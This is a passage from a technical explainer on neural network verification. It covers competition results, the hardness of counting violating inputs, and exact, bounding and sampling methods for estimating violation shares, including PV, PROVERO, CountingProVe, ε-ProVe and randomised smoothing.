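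However, the new network computes a different function. It agrees with the old one in the left and right quarters of the square but not in the other two. At the point (0, 1), for instance, the old network outputs 1 and the new one outputs 0. If the correct output there were 1, the new network would be easier to verify but less accurate.

### Current certified accuracies

Networks trained only for accuracy classify about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The networks in the next table were trained with MTL-IBP, and Ladner and colleagues describe them as state of the art in certified robustness. They come in a standard and a wider version. α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give the highest possible true robust accuracy.

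| Images and permitted change | Version | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
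| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Protecting against larger changes greatly reduces accuracy. When the permitted change grows from two brightness steps to eight (8/255), the standard network for CIFAR-10 loses 26 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and 31 points of certified accuracy. Better verification could recover little of the lost certified accuracy, because only 1.34% of the cases at 8/255 timed out. For about a fifth of all test images, the 8/255 network classifies the original correctly, but a permitted change is known to make it misclassify the image.

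At 2/255, the verifier's limits matter more. With 1,000 seconds per image, it could not establish which version is more robust. Certified accuracy is 66.04% for the standard version and 60.28% for the wide one, but the wide version may still be more robust. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, which is more than the standard version could reach even if all of its undecided cases turned out to be robust.

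The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks also used about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. The competition included 60 problems from these networks, 18 of which had timed out before, with an average time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found the same 11 violations as the winner but did not prove that the specification held in any case.

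Certified training also helps explain the results on the ResNets in the earlier table, because their developers used CROWN during training. One of the two CIFAR-100 networks has almost the same design as ResNet18, on which DeepPoly took around 40 hours per image in 2021. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the problems on these two networks within 100 seconds each. The improvement reflects better algorithms and graphics processors, and also networks that are easier to verify.

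### Progress since 2025

The 2025 competition used the same three machines and scoring as the 2026 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Seven verifiers took part in 2025 and 13 in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won both times. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026. VGG-16, the electricity-grid networks and the Relusplitter networks all moved from the extended track to the regular track, which means that at least half of the 2026 participants wanted to compete on them.

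The scores cannot measure progress from year to year, because the organisers rescale them to each year's best tool and the problems change. A tool could solve many more problems than in the previous year and still lose points if its rivals improved faster. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include benchmarks designed for comparisons between years.

The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, which makes it close to a fixed reference point. It fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, when Vibecheck and PyRAT overtook it. Vibecheck is a new tool, and PyRAT had switched from the machine without a graphics processor to one with it. But NeuralSAT lost about 140 points for wrong answers on two benchmarks, and would otherwise have stayed ahead of PyRAT. Its fall is therefore only weak evidence that the other tools improved.

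The search methods provide clearer evidence. Kaulen and colleagues include a statement by the α,β-CROWN team that Clip-and-Verify, then new, more than halved both problem size and running time when verifying Lyapunov functions. This is a large gain for one year, although worst-case running time remains exponential.

The largest network, VGG-16, has been a benchmark since at least 2022, with the same 138 million parameters. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), its specifications then allowed changes to at most about 95,000 of the 150,528 inputs, because the program that reads specification files could not handle all of them. Four years later, the specifications allow changes to every input.

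## How can the share of violating inputs be bounded with certainty?

The competition's verifiers can stop at the first counterexample, but a verifier that proves how much of an input set violates a specification has to account for all the violating inputs. It can either count them exactly or prove a lower and an upper bound on their share. Exact counts are practical only for small problems, but bounds can answer a question about the share while they are still far apart.

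### Why counting is harder than finding

Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether valid evidence, such as a counterexample, exists. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, which involve counting the pieces of valid evidence. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would make every problem in #P fast to solve, and #P-complete if it is also in #P.

Counting counterexamples is at least as hard as determining whether any exist, because the count answers that question too. Counting can be hard even when finding a counterexample is easy. For example, to find an assignment that makes a 3-SAT formula false, you only have to pick one clause and make its three literals false. But if you could quickly count all such assignments, you could solve 3-SAT, because a formula with n variables is satisfiable exactly when fewer than 2ⁿ assignments make it false.

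Baluta and colleagues proved that counting violations is #P-hard for binarized networks. Their proof turns a formula into a network whose inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. One neuron per clause adds the clause's parts, with a minus sign for negated variables. For "x1 or x2 or not x3", the sum is x1 + x2 − x3. The neuron outputs −1 if the sum is −3, which happens only when all three parts are false, and +1 otherwise. A final neuron adds the outputs for all m clauses and outputs 1 only if the total is m. If the specification forbids an output of 1, the violating inputs are exactly the formula's solutions, so their counts are equal. Because the inputs can only be −1 or +1, this proof avoids the problem with fractional values that affected the original proof for ReLU networks.

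The same translation shows that no fast randomised method can guarantee an estimate within any chosen percentage of the true count, unless such methods can solve every problem in NP. An estimate within 10% of the true count, for example, must be zero if there are no violations and positive if there is even one, so it shows whether a counterexample exists.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, extended counting to ordinary deep neural networks (DNNs). They round inputs to a fixed number of digits, so that the number of violating inputs is finite, and divide that number by the total number of inputs to get the violation share. They prove that this counting problem is #P-complete by matching each solution of a formula to exactly one violating input in the translation by Katz and colleagues. This one-to-one match requires the corrected translation, which excludes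 fractional inputs.

### Counting with yes-or-no queries

Marzari and colleagues also give an exact algorithm that uses an ordinary complete verifier as a subroutine. For each part of the input set, the algorithm runs one query to look for an input that violates the specification and another to look for an input that satisfies it.

- If no input violates the specification, the part adds nothing to the count.
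- If no input satisfies it, the whole part counts as violating.
- If both kinds of input exist, the algorithm cuts the part in half and repeats the queries on each half.

In one example, a small network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and the specification requires that its output not be negative. If each input has two decimal places, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible input pairs. The algorithm counts 8,951 pairs that violate the specification, or 87.7%.

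The algorithm needs many queries, and each one is an NP-complete problem. The parts of the input space that need the most queries lie along the boundary between compliant and violating inputs. For specification B, which limits the example network's output to 1.5, some of this boundary runs diagonally, so no finite set of axis-aligned boxes can match it exactly. The algorithm keeps finding parts there that contain both kinds of input until it reaches the limit of numerical precision. Most of this work is unnecessary for someone who only needs to know whether the share of violating inputs is below 15%.

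### Bounding the share from both sides

Boetius and colleagues avoid this effort with an algorithm called PV, for Probabilistic Verification. It applies branch and bound to a probability instead of a yes-or-no question:

1. Start with the whole input set as one undecided box. The probability of a violation lies between 0 and 1.
2. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability. PV handles many boxes at once.
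3. Compute limits on the output in each of these boxes by bound propagation.
4. If the limits show that the specification holds throughout a box, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound. If they show that it fails throughout, add the box's probability to the lower bound.
5. Cut each remaining box in two and return to step 2.

The resulting interval always contains the true probability. Let C be the union of the boxes in which the specification provably holds, V the union of those in which it provably fails, and U the undecided rest. Together they fill the input set, and they overlap only at their edges. Every input in V is a violation, and every violation lies in V or U. Therefore

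P(V) ≤ P(violation) ≤ P(V) + P(U) = 1 − P(C)

The interval is correct however the algorithm chooses and cuts the boxes, as long as the limits on the output are valid and the probabilities of the boxes are exact. Bad choices only make the interval wider. Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors in the probabilities for later work.

The probability of a box is easy to compute when the inputs are independent, because it is the product of the probabilities of the box's sides. If the inputs are normally distributed but depend on each other, PV adds a linear layer before the network to produce them from independent inputs. PV can also handle inputs with no upper limit by cutting their range at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the open-ended remainder has almost no probability.

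### The example network in 64 cells

The example network's input square shows how the quality of the limits affects the interval. We divide the square into 64 equal cells with sides of 0.25 and treat all inputs as equally likely. The true share of inputs that violate specification B is 14.06%.

| Limits used in each cell | Cells that provably violate B | Cells that provably satisfy B | Undecided | Violation share |
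|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 2 | 48 | 14 | 3.1% to 25% |
| Linear bounds | 8 | 52 | 4 | 12.5% to 18.75% |
| Exact limits | 8 | 54 | 2 | 12.5% to 15.6% |

(The table ignores the edges of the cells, which have no area.)

In the cell where x1 lies between 0.75 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.25, every output is at least 1.5. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of only 1.25, because it adds the smallest possible inputs of the first and second neurons, 0.75 and 0.5. Linear bounds add the expressions for these inputs, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, to get 2·x1, which gives the correct lower bound of 1.5.

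Linear bounds leave four cells undecided. Two contain both complying and violating inputs, because the diagonal edge of a violating triangle runs through them. The other two comply everywhere, but their upper limit of 1.625 is too high to prove it. Dividing each undecided cell into quarters narrows the interval as follows.

| Rounds of cutting | Undecided pieces | Violation share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12.50% to 18.75% |
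| 1 | 6 | 13.28% to 15.63% |
| 2 | 10 | 13.67% to 14.65% |
| 3 | 18 | 13.87% to 14.31% |

The third round reaches the precision of a 4,096-cell grid after 144 bound calculations, because it skips pieces that are already settled. PV would need even fewer calculations if it started from the whole square. Its first cut could separate the left half, where linear bounds give an upper limit of 1.33, which settles 32 of the 64 cells in one calculation.

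The same cells also work for other input distributions. If x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cells on the right have twice their earlier probability and those on the left have none. Using the original 64 cells, the probability of a violation is then between 25% and 37.5%, with no new calculation on the network. The true value is 28.1%.

### When the interval is sure to settle the question

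An engineer may want to know whether the violation share is at most 15%. The second round above proves that it is. If the limit is 14%, the lower bound exceeds 14% after five rounds, which proves that the network fails to meet the limit. But if the limit is exactly 9/64, the true share, the interval always includes values above and below the limit, so PV runs forever.

Boetius and colleagues therefore prove completeness only if the true value is not exactly at the threshold. They also exclude networks whose output equals the specification's limit over a region with positive probability, because the computed bounds might approach that value without ever reaching it. In practice, a slightly stricter threshold or specification avoids both cases.

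The remaining conditions concern the algorithm. Its computed output bounds must converge to the true output as a box shrinks to a point, as they do with interval propagation and CROWN. It must eventually select every undecided box with positive probability, which it does if it always picks the most probable boxes. It must also keep splitting along every input dimension, which it does if it always cuts the longest side.

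The rule that Boetius and colleagues used in their experiments does not meet this last condition. It uses interval propagation to estimate how much each possible cut would improve the limits, then makes the most promising one, so it might never cut along some input. They chose it for speed. It solved all 18 fairness problems within 15 minutes each, while cutting the longest side solved eight. A compromise that cuts the longest side every tenth time has the completeness guarantee and also solved all 18, slightly more slowly.

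### Ranking the ACAS Xu networks

PV's main speed comparison is with SpaceScanner, an earlier tool that divides the input set into flat-sided regions. Each problem is to compute how likely an ACAS Xu network is to choose a particular advisory when the distance and direction to the intruder vary around a reference situation by up to 5% of their full range. PV narrowed each of 125 such probabilities to within 0.1 percentage points. It took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most, on a ten-year-old four-core processor. SpaceScanner's developers had reported an average of 33 minutes on a better machine. The two tools' problems were not identical, because SpaceScanner's code and the original training data are not public and Boetius and colleagues had to draw their own reference situations. The problems also suit a method that cuts boxes, as PV does, because only two inputs vary.

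Property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score. It is harder because all five inputs vary. Boetius and colleagues compared PV's bounds with exact counts from ProVe_SLR, a tool from Marzari's research group that ran on a modern graphics processor.

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour | Exact share | Time for exact count |
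|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

After an hour, PV's intervals no longer overlap, which is enough to prove how the networks rank, even without the exact counts. Reluplex's verdicts could not provide this ranking. Network 4-9 violates the property least and network 5-8 most, with a more than sixfold difference between them.

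The bounds can also remain too wide to be useful. After an hour, PV had proved only that between 0% and 15.23% of inputs violate property 8, even though Reluplex had found a counterexample in 2017. A single counterexample has no volume, so the lower bound stays at 0% until PV finds a box in which every input violates the property. For property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, the interval after an hour was 0% to 30.45%.

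### Fairness as a ratio of probabilities

Some specifications compare several probabilities. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires that a network's rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group be at least a set fraction, often 0.8, of the rate for an advantaged group. PV bounds each probability separately and then combines the bounds. Suppose its bounds show that a hiring network accepts between 30% and 34% of women and between 40% and 42% of men. The ratio of the two rates lies between 0.30/0.42, or about 0.71, and 0.34/0.40, or 0.85. This range includes the threshold of 0.8, so PV has to tighten the bounds further.

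On the 18 fairness problems, PV was faster than FairSquare, a 2017 verifier built for such problems, which solved 14 of them. On the problems both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. The networks are tiny, with at most two neurons in their hidden layer, and their only inputs are a person's age, years of education and, in some cases, capital gains.

The verdicts depended on details of the input distribution. The original problems describe people using bell curves without limits, so they give some probability to negative ages. One network satisfied demographic parity under all three of these distributions. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the inputs to realistic ranges, the same network failed under two of the three. Both sets of proofs are correct, but the second applies to a more realistic population.

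A proof that covers many distributions at once would reduce this dependence. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) develops a method for this. The user gives ranges for the probabilities of each input's values and for how strongly the inputs depend on each other. The method computes bounds on the probability of a safe output that hold for every distribution within those ranges. Assuming less makes the bounds wider, because they have to include the answer for each of these distributions.

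### Cutting along the boundary

Li and colleagues use random samples to decide where to cut the boxes, because cutting them in the middle ignores where the violations are. Their method runs the network on sample points in the most probable undecided box and mostly keeps those whose outputs lie close to the limit of the specification. It then fits a regression tree, a simple model that splits the box on one input at a time to group points with similar outputs. CROWN checks each resulting box, and the method adds up probabilities as PV does. Li and colleagues call the decided boxes probabilistic hulls. The samples affect only where the cuts go, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down but cannot make its bounds false.

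They tested it on property 2 for nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. The final intervals were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. ProbStar, a verifier that tracks the linear regions of a ReLU network, was slower on every network, and its intervals were 4.6 to 12.0 points wide. Plain branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks.

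This last result does not show that hulls are better than PV, because the plain version always cuts the longest side. PV solved only eight of the 18 fairness problems with that rule. A comparison with PV's faster rule would be more informative.

All three methods in this test were also allowed to ignore pieces with a probability below 0.00001. The bounds remain sound because these pieces stay undecided, but together they widen the interval. An interval 7.6 percentage points wide means that at least 7,600 pieces were left undecided.

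The second test used two networks that control the landing of a simulated rocket. Their nine inputs include the rocket's position, speed and tilt. When the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side under certain conditions, the network must angle the main engine or fire a side thruster in a given direction. In this test, the methods could ignore pieces with a probability below 0.001.

| Network and direction of tilt | Width of interval, hulls | Width of interval, ProbStar |
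|---|---|---|
| First network, right | 65.2 points | 71.5 points |
| First network, left | 26.5 points | 83.2 points |
| Second network, right | 23.1 points | 55.4 points |
| Second network, left | 7.9 points | 35.7 points |

The hulls took 13 to 34 seconds, so they are a clear improvement over ProbStar. But an interval 65 points wide gives almost no information about whether the rocket is safe. These networks have only 100 hidden neurons, a third as many as an ACAS Xu network, so the number of neurons cannot explain why the intervals are so much wider. The coarser cutoff and the four additional inputs are more likely causes.

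### Pieces that are not boxes

A mixed box contributes nothing to either bound in the methods above, even if almost all of it complies. Zhang and colleagues recover compliant inputs from such boxes. Linear bound propagation produces an expression a·x + b that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the box. Zhang and colleagues find the inputs for which this expression stays within the specification's limit, rather than computing its largest value, as is usual. These inputs provably comply and form a polytope, a region with flat sides. The polytopes from all the boxes lie inside the preimage of the allowed outputs.

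Linear bounds settle most of the area of the four undecided cells in the example network. In the two mixed cells, the bounds are exact and give y = x1 + |x2|, so the line x1 + |x2| = 1.5 separates compliant from violating inputs. In the other two, the upper bound is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·|x2| + 0.125, which stays at or below 1.5 on five sixths of each cell. The original 64 calculations therefore prove compliance on an area of 54⅔ cells instead of 52. The lower bounds prove violations on an area of nine cells instead of eight. The violation share then lies between 14.06% and 14.58%, an interval about a twelfth as wide as before.

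Zhang and colleagues tune the slopes of the linear bounds to make the polytopes larger, whereas α-CROWN tunes them to tighten a single limit. They then split the region where the polytope leaves out the largest volume of compliant inputs, either along an input or according to whether an unstable neuron is on or off.

Splitting neurons can be far more efficient than cutting boxes. In the example network, it divides the square into its four quarters, and the output is linear in each. These four pieces are enough to compute the exact share of 9/64, which upright boxes can only approach. Boetius and colleagues consider neuron splitting a promising direction for PV too, but the pieces would no longer be boxes, and computing their probabilities would take a lot of computation.

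Computing the exact volume of a polytope also takes a lot of computation. During the search, Zhang and colleagues estimate volumes by drawing random points and counting how many fall inside. They use the estimates only to choose which piece to split next and to tune the slopes, so every input in the final polytopes still provably complies. A guaranteed percentage, however, also requires the exact volume of those polytopes. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to classifiers of handwritten digits, whose 784-pixel images were too large for earlier preimage methods. For such networks, the method can describe a region of inputs that the network provably classifies correctly, even when a standard verifier cannot prove robustness.

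### Why many inputs defeat splitting

Boetius and colleagues measured the effect of additional inputs with a set of problems called MiniACSIncome. The problems use small networks, each with a single layer of ten neurons, that predict from United States census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. PV checks the networks for demographic parity between the sexes. The first network receives only the person's sex, and each later network adds one variable, such as education or weekly working hours.

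| Variables | Possible inputs | PV's running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 seconds |
| 2 | 16 | 41 seconds |
| 3 | 382 | 121 seconds |
| 4 | 38,000 | 219 seconds |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 seconds |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 seconds |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 seconds |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | More than 1 hour |

Testing every possible input is faster than PV for up to three variables and slower after that. From three to seven variables, each added variable increased PV's time by less than a factor of two. If the time had doubled again with the eighth variable, it would have reached 44 minutes, but PV had not reached a result after an hour, so the eighth variable more than doubled the time.

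The number of neurons mattered much less. With four variables, the running time barely changed for networks with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer or with ten layers of ten neurons. This may be partly because the larger networks were no more accurate than the small one, so their decision boundaries were probably no more complicated.

Each extra input increases the number of pieces needed to narrow the interval, because the boundary gains a dimension. In the 64-cell example, the boundary is a line, and each round of cutting roughly halved the interval's width while roughly doubling the number of undecided pieces. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface, and halving the width takes four times as many pieces. With d inputs, it takes 2^(d−1) times as many, which is 16 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 256 for the nine of the rocket controller. The growth is slower if the boundary depends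 on only a few of the inputs, because a good splitting rule then doesn't split the others.

For images, splitting the input region into boxes can fail even when violations are extremely rare. The classifier described earlier changes its label when the sum of its 3,072 input numbers rises by more than 320ε, which random changes of up to ε per number almost never cause. Cutting the range of every input in half creates 2^3072 boxes. In a typical box, about half the inputs can still rise by ε, so the sum can rise by about 1,536ε and the box remains undecided. Settling most of the volume would take about ten pieces per input, or 10^3072 boxes. In practice, splitting therefore cannot prove even that the violation share is below 50%.

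The compliant inputs of this classifier are exactly those whose changes add up to at most 320ε, and they form a single polytope. The remaining step is to find its volume in 3,072 dimensions, which random samples can estimate without dividing the input set.

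## What do sampling methods gain, and what kind of guarantee do they leave?

Random sampling avoids the explosion in the number of boxes because it never divides the input set. You draw an input from the stated distribution, run the network, and record whether the output breaks the specification. A larger network makes each run slower, but the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the network's size or how many inputs it takes. A few thousand samples are therefore enough to bound the violation share of the 3,072-input classifier, which splitting could not do.

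An unlucky set of samples can produce a false bound, so sampling methods are at best probably sound, meaning that the probability of a false bound is small and set by the user in advance.

### How many samples a bound needs

Let p be the true violation share and p̂ the share among n independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by t or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·e^(−2nt²)

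If you accept an error probability of δ, solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, t is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Suppose 141 of 1,000 random points in the example network's square violate specification B, which limits the output to 1.5. The violation share then lies between 9.8% and 18.4% with 95% confidence. The true value is 14.06%. Linear bounds on 64 cells guaranteed a narrower interval, 12.5% to 18.75%, so sampling has no advantage on a network with two inputs.

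Hoeffding's formula is valid for every possible p, which makes it too cautious when p is far from 50%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution narrows the interval for the same 141 violations to roughly 12% to 16%. With either method, ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many samples. Hoeffding's formula requires about 18,400 samples for an error of at most one percentage point, and 1.84 million for a tenth of a point.

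Far fewer samples are enough to show that violations are rare, provided none turn up. If the share of violations is p, all n samples comply with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 samples without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is therefore about 0.1%. Ruling out a share of one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million samples.

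### PROVERO: testing against a threshold

You can decide whether a share is below 10% without knowing it to three decimal places. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) used this to build PROVERO, a tool described in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. The user sets a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the violation share is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is above θ + η, it returns "no" with at least that probability. If the share is between θ and θ + η, the answer has no guarantee.

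PROVERO repeatedly tests whether the share is below one value, θ1, or above a larger one, θ2. Each test takes

N = (√(3·θ1) + √(2·θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² · ln(1/δ')

samples, where δ' is the part of δ that PROVERO allots to that test. A wide gap between θ1 and θ2 makes the test cheap, so PROVERO starts with wide gaps on both sides of the threshold and halves them until one test succeeds or the gap shrinks to η.

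In one example, the threshold is 10%, the tolerance 0.1 percentage points, the error probability 1%, and the true share 30%. PROVERO's adaptive test needs 4,246 samples to return "no", while Baluta and colleagues calculate that plain estimation would need more than 55 million. But their formula for plain estimation is loose. Hoeffding's gives 10.6 million for the same precision, so the adaptive test saves about a fifth as many samples as their comparison suggests.

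The saving can disappear if violations are very rare. With a threshold of 0.01% and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, PROVERO used 80,424 samples per image on average. By its own formula, a single test of 0.01% against 0.11% needs only about 19,000 samples when given the full 1% error probability. At these settings, the wide tests can only end early with a "no", so their samples are wasted if the network complies.

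PROVERO's main achievement was scaling to large networks. Baluta and colleagues applied it to 33 classifiers of handwritten digits and five of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest network had about 50 million neurons. PROVERO returned a "yes" or "no" on more than 95% of the digit problems within ten minutes each, and on more than 98% of the ImageNet problems within 33 minutes. ERAN, a leading incomplete verifier at the time, timed out on all five ImageNet networks. α,β-CROWN can now prove specifications for a network with the same design as VGG-16, one of those five.

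### CountingProVe: following one branch at random

CountingProVe combines sampling with exact counting. Marzari and colleagues developed it because their exact algorithm, which cuts the input set in half until every part is settled, takes too long. CountingProVe follows only one branch of this process:

1. Sample some violating inputs and cut the input set so that about half of them lie on each side.
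2. Choose one side by a coin toss and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count.
4. Multiply the violating volume in that piece by 2^s, where s is the number of cuts.

The estimate is unbiased even when the cuts divide the violations unevenly, because each violating input is still in the remaining region after s coin tosses with probability 2^(−s). If you cut the example network's square along x2 = 0, each half contains half of the area that violates specification B, so doubling the count from either half gives the exact share. A cut along x1 = 0 puts all the violations in the right half, so the estimate is either 0% or 28.1%, but the average is still 14.06%.

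CountingProVe gets a lower bound by dividing each estimate by 2^β, for a small β, and keeping the lowest of t repetitions. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a given factor, the probability that all t values are too high is at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so the lower bound is correct with 99.2% probability. Counting the compliant inputs in the same way gives the upper bound. Marzari and colleagues state at least 99% confidence for the whole interval, but if each bound can fail with 0.8% probability, both are guaranteed to hold with only about 98.4% probability.

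For a network with two inputs, the exact count took 234 minutes and gave 20.78%, while CountingProVe took 42 minutes and gave an interval of 19.7% to 22.6%. On ACAS Xu property 2, the exact counter had not finished after 24 hours. CountingProVe took about four hours per network and gave an interval of 0.45% to 5.01% for network 2-1.

Plain sampling is much faster and more precise on that network. In a later study, the same research group drew a million random inputs for network 2-1 in 0.6 seconds and found that 0.75% violated the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share lies between 0.59% and 0.91% with 99% confidence. CountingProVe took four hours to produce an interval about 14 times as wide. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) also found in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that CountingProVe estimates shares below about 1% poorly.

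### ε-ProVe: locating the compliant regions

An engineer needs to know where the violations are to retrain the network or block dangerous inputs, and a violation share does not show this. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe to locate them. It draws random inputs from a box and labels the box "safe" if they all comply with the specification and "unsafe" if they all violate it. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in half and samples each half, repeating this until the boxes reach a minimum size.

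The guarantee comes from a result that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If n random inputs from a box all comply, then with confidence 1 − R^n, at least a fraction R of the box complies. Marzari and colleagues chose R = 99.5% and wanted 99.9% confidence that this holds for all the boxes at once. For up to 10,000 boxes, this takes about 3,250 samples per box, and they used 3,500.

A "safe" box may therefore contain up to 0.5% violating inputs. If one input in 10,000 violates the specification, the box still has a 70% chance of passing the test. For ACAS Xu network 2-1, ε-ProVe labelled 2,462 boxes "safe" in 27 seconds, covering 97.47% of the input set. Under the guarantee, those boxes may still contain violating inputs that make up as much as 0.49% of the whole set, almost two thirds of the 0.75% that sampling found. For network 3-3, ε-ProVe labelled the entire input set "safe", and an ordinary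 verifier, VeriNet, then proved that it contained no violations.

Sampling is much faster when the exact count is slow. On the two-input network, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find 335 boxes covering 78.5% of the input space, while the exact method took 234 minutes to find that 79.1% complies. On a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took one minute, and its "safe" boxes covered 64.7% of the input space, compared with a sampled estimate of 67.6%.

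### Importance splitting for rare violations

Three million runs of VGG-16 take about two and a half hours at the speed Baluta and colleagues measured, 0.003 seconds per run. Ruling out a violation share of one in a billion would take 104 days. Webb's method, from the 2018 study that argued for estimating the probability of violation, uses importance splitting to reach such small probabilities in stages:

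1. Draw, say, 1,000 random inputs and score each by how close its output comes to a violation.
2. Keep the best-scoring tenth and note the lowest score among them.
3. Copy the survivors and move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below that score.
4. Repeat until the required score reaches the specification's limit.

The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions, so six stages that each keep one tenth correspond to one in a million. Suppose the limit for the example network were 1.996, which its output exceeds on 0.1% of the square. The top tenth of the first inputs would have outputs above about 1.63. The second stage would raise this threshold to about 1.96, and the third would reach 1.996.

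Unlike an estimate from a plain sample, this one comes with no guarantee for a fixed number of runs. The copies descend from the same few survivors, so they are not independent and Hoeffding's formula does not apply. Baluta and colleagues likewise criticise Webb's method for not letting the user set a confidence level. The estimate's accuracy depends on the scores that steer the copies. The ridge network's output is zero except on a narrow strip, so the scores give no guidance elsewhere. If the strip were a million times narrower, the first 1,000 inputs would almost certainly miss it, every input would score the same, and nothing would lead the copies towards the violations. An estimate near zero could then mean either that violations are rare or that the method missed them.

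### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far leave the network as it is. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier f with a new one, g, which is easier to certify. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to every input value, and returns the class that f would choose most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps the same answer within a radius of

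R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If nothing else is known about the other classes, p_B can be set to 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

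The formula covers the worst possible arrangement of f's classes. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the most frequent class loses probability fastest if its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. In that case, a class with a probability of 90% drops to 50% after a move of 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. With any other arrangement, the same drop requires a move at least as long.

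Computing p_A exactly is impractical, so the certifier runs f on many noisy copies and derives a lower bound on p_A with, say, 99.9% confidence. The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the radius only to about 4.35σ. More noise increases the possible radius but also makes the images harder to classify.

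On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, and 12% at 3. The result at 0.5 became a standard reference point. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised it to 71% by putting a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reported an average improvement of 5.3% over diffusion-based methods, and up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about 1/85 of the computation per image.

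A Euclidean radius of 0.5 allows only small changes when they are spread across a whole photograph. In a photograph of 150,528 numbers, one number may change by half the brightness range, but if all of them change equally, each can change by only a third of a brightness step. Changing every number by a full step requires a radius of about 1.52, and the 2019 classifiers certified only about 29% of images at 1.5.

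**The certificate applies to g, not f.** Suppose f labels an input "high" if the ridge network's output exceeds 1.5, which happens only for x1 between 0.115 and 0.125, and "low" otherwise. At x1 = 0.114, f returns "low", but increasing x1 by just over 0.001 changes the label to "high". With σ = 0.1, f labels about 96% of noisy copies "low", so g has a certified radius of about 0.175. That radius includes the whole ridge, where g returns "low" even though f returns "high".

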